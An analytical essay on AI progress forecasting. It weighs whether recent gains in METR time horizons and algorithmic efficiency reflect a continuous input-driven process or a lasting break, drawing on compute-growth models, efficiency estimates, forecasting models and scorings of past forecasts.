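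These forecasts did badly. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released after the analysis broke with the predicted path. In METR's November 2026 update, time horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months. The single curve was also poorly supported, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the horizon rather than its logarithm. In such a fit, a 10% miss on a three-hour horizon counts for far more than missing GPT-4's five minutes entirely, so the newest few models largely determined the curve's shape.

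Ge and colleagues reasonably presented the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm forecast, and allowed that another breakthrough would postpone it, so the failure of two particular curves doesn't refute the general account. The airspeed record shows how a series of breakthroughs can end. According to Astral Codex Ten, the record rose through three or four generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limit, until ramjets stopped at about 3,500 km/h and nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor.

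### Compute and research effort as the clock

Progress may also depend on developers' inputs. More compute allows larger models and more experiments, and more researchers can try more ideas. If these inputs grow faster, progress per year speeds up even though the relation between inputs and results has not changed.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this into a model. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the compute spent on experiments. They assume that

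dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) · R^λ

Here b measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better, and λ measures how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ/A^b. If R grows steadily, A settles at the pace that keeps this ratio constant:

growth rate of A = (λ/b) × growth rate of R

Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/b at OpenAI and estimate that the time horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power of 0.454. The next table applies both numbers to two cases. In the first, training and experimental compute each grow 4.2-fold a year, the usual figure for frontier training. In the second, they each grow half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

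| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic progress per year | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2× | 3.9× | 6.5 months |
| 2.05× | 2.0× | 13 months |

If compute growth slowed, a chart of time horizon against date would show a clear break, although no parameter in the model had changed. Whitfill and colleagues applied this idea to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If progress depends on researchers as well as experiments, and the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would slow the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

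They have some direct evidence from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which developers trained models of different sizes with essentially the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, a compute slowdown would delay models that can do one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

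Compute may also affect which ideas researchers notice. Forethought points out that with today's compute budgets, even a badly built transformer would be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers could hardly overlook it for long.

The best objection comes from research on other technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared two rules for falling costs. Under "Moore's law", in the paper's broad sense, cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under "Wright's law", it falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. If the logarithm of cumulative production rises by a constant r a year, and the logarithm of cost changes by ω for each unit of that rise, then the logarithm of cost changes by ωr every year, as under Moore's law. The two rules made similar forecasts for the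 51 products and technologies in the study because production had mostly grown smoothly, and the rules can be told apart only when the input, here production, grows unevenly.

AI has the same problem, since compute has grown steadily for years. Evidence from other technologies doesn't clearly favour inputs as the explanation, either. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) treats long-run improvement as independent of measures of effort such as the number of patents. The case for inputs is stronger in AI, where the gains from some of the most important methods grow with compute.

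However, inputs do not easily explain the speed-up in 2024. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. In their model, shortening the time horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 would require compute growth to rise from 4.2-fold a year to about 16-fold. METR changed its tasks between the two doubling-time estimates, but that alone seems unlikely to explain so large a difference. An input other than compute would have had to grow unusually fast, perhaps the work that went into reinforcement learning, which nobody has measured well.

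### When AI systems do some of the research

AI assistance makes research effort depend on earlier progress. Suppose for simplicity that AI systems did all the research and that their useful effort rose in proportion to A. Replacing R with A makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−b), so the growth rate rises over time if λ/b is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the corresponding quantity r and reaches the same condition, adding that returns get worse as software approaches its physical limits. The estimate of 0.95 is close to 1, but it is too uncertain to show whether the value for AI research is above or below 1.

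If the ratio is above 1, a single unchanging relation produces a curve that keeps bending upwards. An analyst who fits straight lines to it would find one break after another. Whitfill and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that compute, not research labour, limits progress.

That assumption looks less safe now that METR has attributed most of Anthropic's current speed-up to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's estimate as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their forecasts had given this acceleration less than a 4% chance of occurring by November 2026. The surprise shows that nobody had measured the relation between inputs and progress well enough to predict what happened. It doesn't show that progress stopped depending on inputs, since their model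 already included AI assistance. Still, a continuous process with poorly known parameters is not much easier to forecast than a break.

### Projecting the early rate to 2026

The simplest case for continuity is that the earlier rate of progress still holds. If training efficiency doubled every eight months, it would double nine times from 2020 to 2026, a 512-fold gain. For comparison, the table extends some later yearly rates over the same six years.

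| Estimate | Yearly factor | Over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Early rate | 2.8× | 512× |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 1.6× | 17× |
| Patel and Han's public recipes and data | 1.9× | 44× |
| Speedrun plus better use of data | 2.2× | 110× |
| GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b | 2× to 5× | 64× to 16,000× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, from time horizons | 3.5× | 1,800× |

The early rate is in the middle of this range. The last estimate is closest to it in yearly terms, and Whitfill and colleagues note the match. They derived that estimate by working out how much effective compute the growth in time horizons would need, then subtracting the growth in training compute. Its 95% interval is about 1.9× to 37× a year.

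These comparisons can't refute much, because the early estimate's interval is wide enough to cover every central estimate in the table.

More seriously, the early and later figures measure different things, so they could agree by accident. Unlike the early rate, the estimate from time horizons includes post-training, and most of its data come from after the switch to the transformer. Multiplying Patel and Han's 44-fold gain by a tenfold gain from reasoning gives 440-fold, which is close to 512-fold, but this combines pretraining progress at well below the old rate with a gain that may happen only once. It also mixes different kinds of tests. The slower pretraining progress and the gain from reasoning could cancel out and look like continuity until the gain from reasoning stopped. If nothing replaced it, the following six years would bring another 44-fold gain, not another 512-fold.

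### How forecasting models treat software progress

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" report, which forecast when AI would match human abilities, assumed a constant yearly rate of algorithmic progress. She based the rate mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, then lowered it because she expected slower progress on harder goals. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her rate, about 1.3× a year, with the 3.0× a year that Epoch AI later found. Over six years, her rate gives a 5-fold gain, while Epoch AI's gives a 730-fold gain. According to the post, her rate accounts for most of the report's error. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

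This supports continuity, because the forecast's error was in the rate it chose, not in its assumption that the rate was constant. Astral Codex Ten counts only two kinks in the record, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in time horizons around 2024. It considers the second too small to matter much in a forecast spanning twelve orders of magnitude of compute, but that kink matters a great deal in a forecast of the next three years.

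In other models, software efficiency depends on inputs such as research effort. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE first estimate how many research tasks AI can automate. This automation adds to research effort, which raises software efficiency, though each further gain takes more effort than the last. METR's simple extrapolation has no separate term for software. It projects the time horizon as a function of date, which implicitly assumes that every input keeps growing as before.

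The AI Futures Project's model has three main inputs: compute for experiments, coding work, and "research taste" (skill at choosing and interpreting experiments). Slower growth in compute or staff slows the progress it forecasts, and automation speeds that progress up. The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute it would take to automate coding fully. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had added revenue and the speed-up that engineers get from AI as guides to that estimate (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They were unsure what time horizon full automation would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

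Even with an elaborate forecasting model, someone has to choose the current rate of progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), two of the forecasters cut their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because new AI models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

### What Todd's scoring says about extrapolation

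Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

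Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old and new trends. Progress stayed on the new one. Suppose the old doubling time is 7 months and the new one is 3.6. Over 18 months, capability grows 6-fold on the old trend, 32-fold on the new one and 14-fold halfway between, so a halfway forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.3.

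This is decent evidence that the change in capability trends was more than a lucky run of models. We can infer little from it about algorithms, because the forecasts were about test scores and revenue. Part of Todd's error also came from not appreciating that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Not every forecast failed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the score on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. Some forecasts were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027, their scenario of very rapid progress. They later raised that figure to about 75%.

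A forecaster with no theory could use Lindy's law, which Astral Codex Ten recommends for processes nobody understands. It predicts that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. A trend that has lasted T years then has a probability of t/(T + t) of ending within the next t years. The chance that the current trend in AI progress ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%, if the trend is dated from 2019, but 2/4.7, or 43%, if it is dated from April 2024. Forecasters can't use the rule to determine whether there was a break, because they have to decide that before applying it.

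### Where continuity and a break would disagree

The accounts do make different predictions, mostly about measurements that nobody has published yet.

| Observation | One continuous process | A lasting break |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute, not date | Methods improve at about the same yearly rate before and after February 2026 | Methods improve faster from then on, beyond any one-time recovery |
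| Old and new methods rerun every year with the same compute and reference algorithm | The average yearly gain stays about the same | The average yearly gain changes and doesn't return |
| Growth in compute slows | Capability growth slows roughly in proportion | Capability growth departs from the old proportion |
| Several new methods arrive after reasoning | Their sizes and spacing resemble earlier ones | They are consistently larger or more frequent |
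| AI systems do more of the research | Each unit of total research effort, human and AI, yields what the old relation predicts | Each unit yields lastingly more or less than that |

The first comparison needs no new experiments, since OpenAI already knows how much compute it used to train each of its 13 models.
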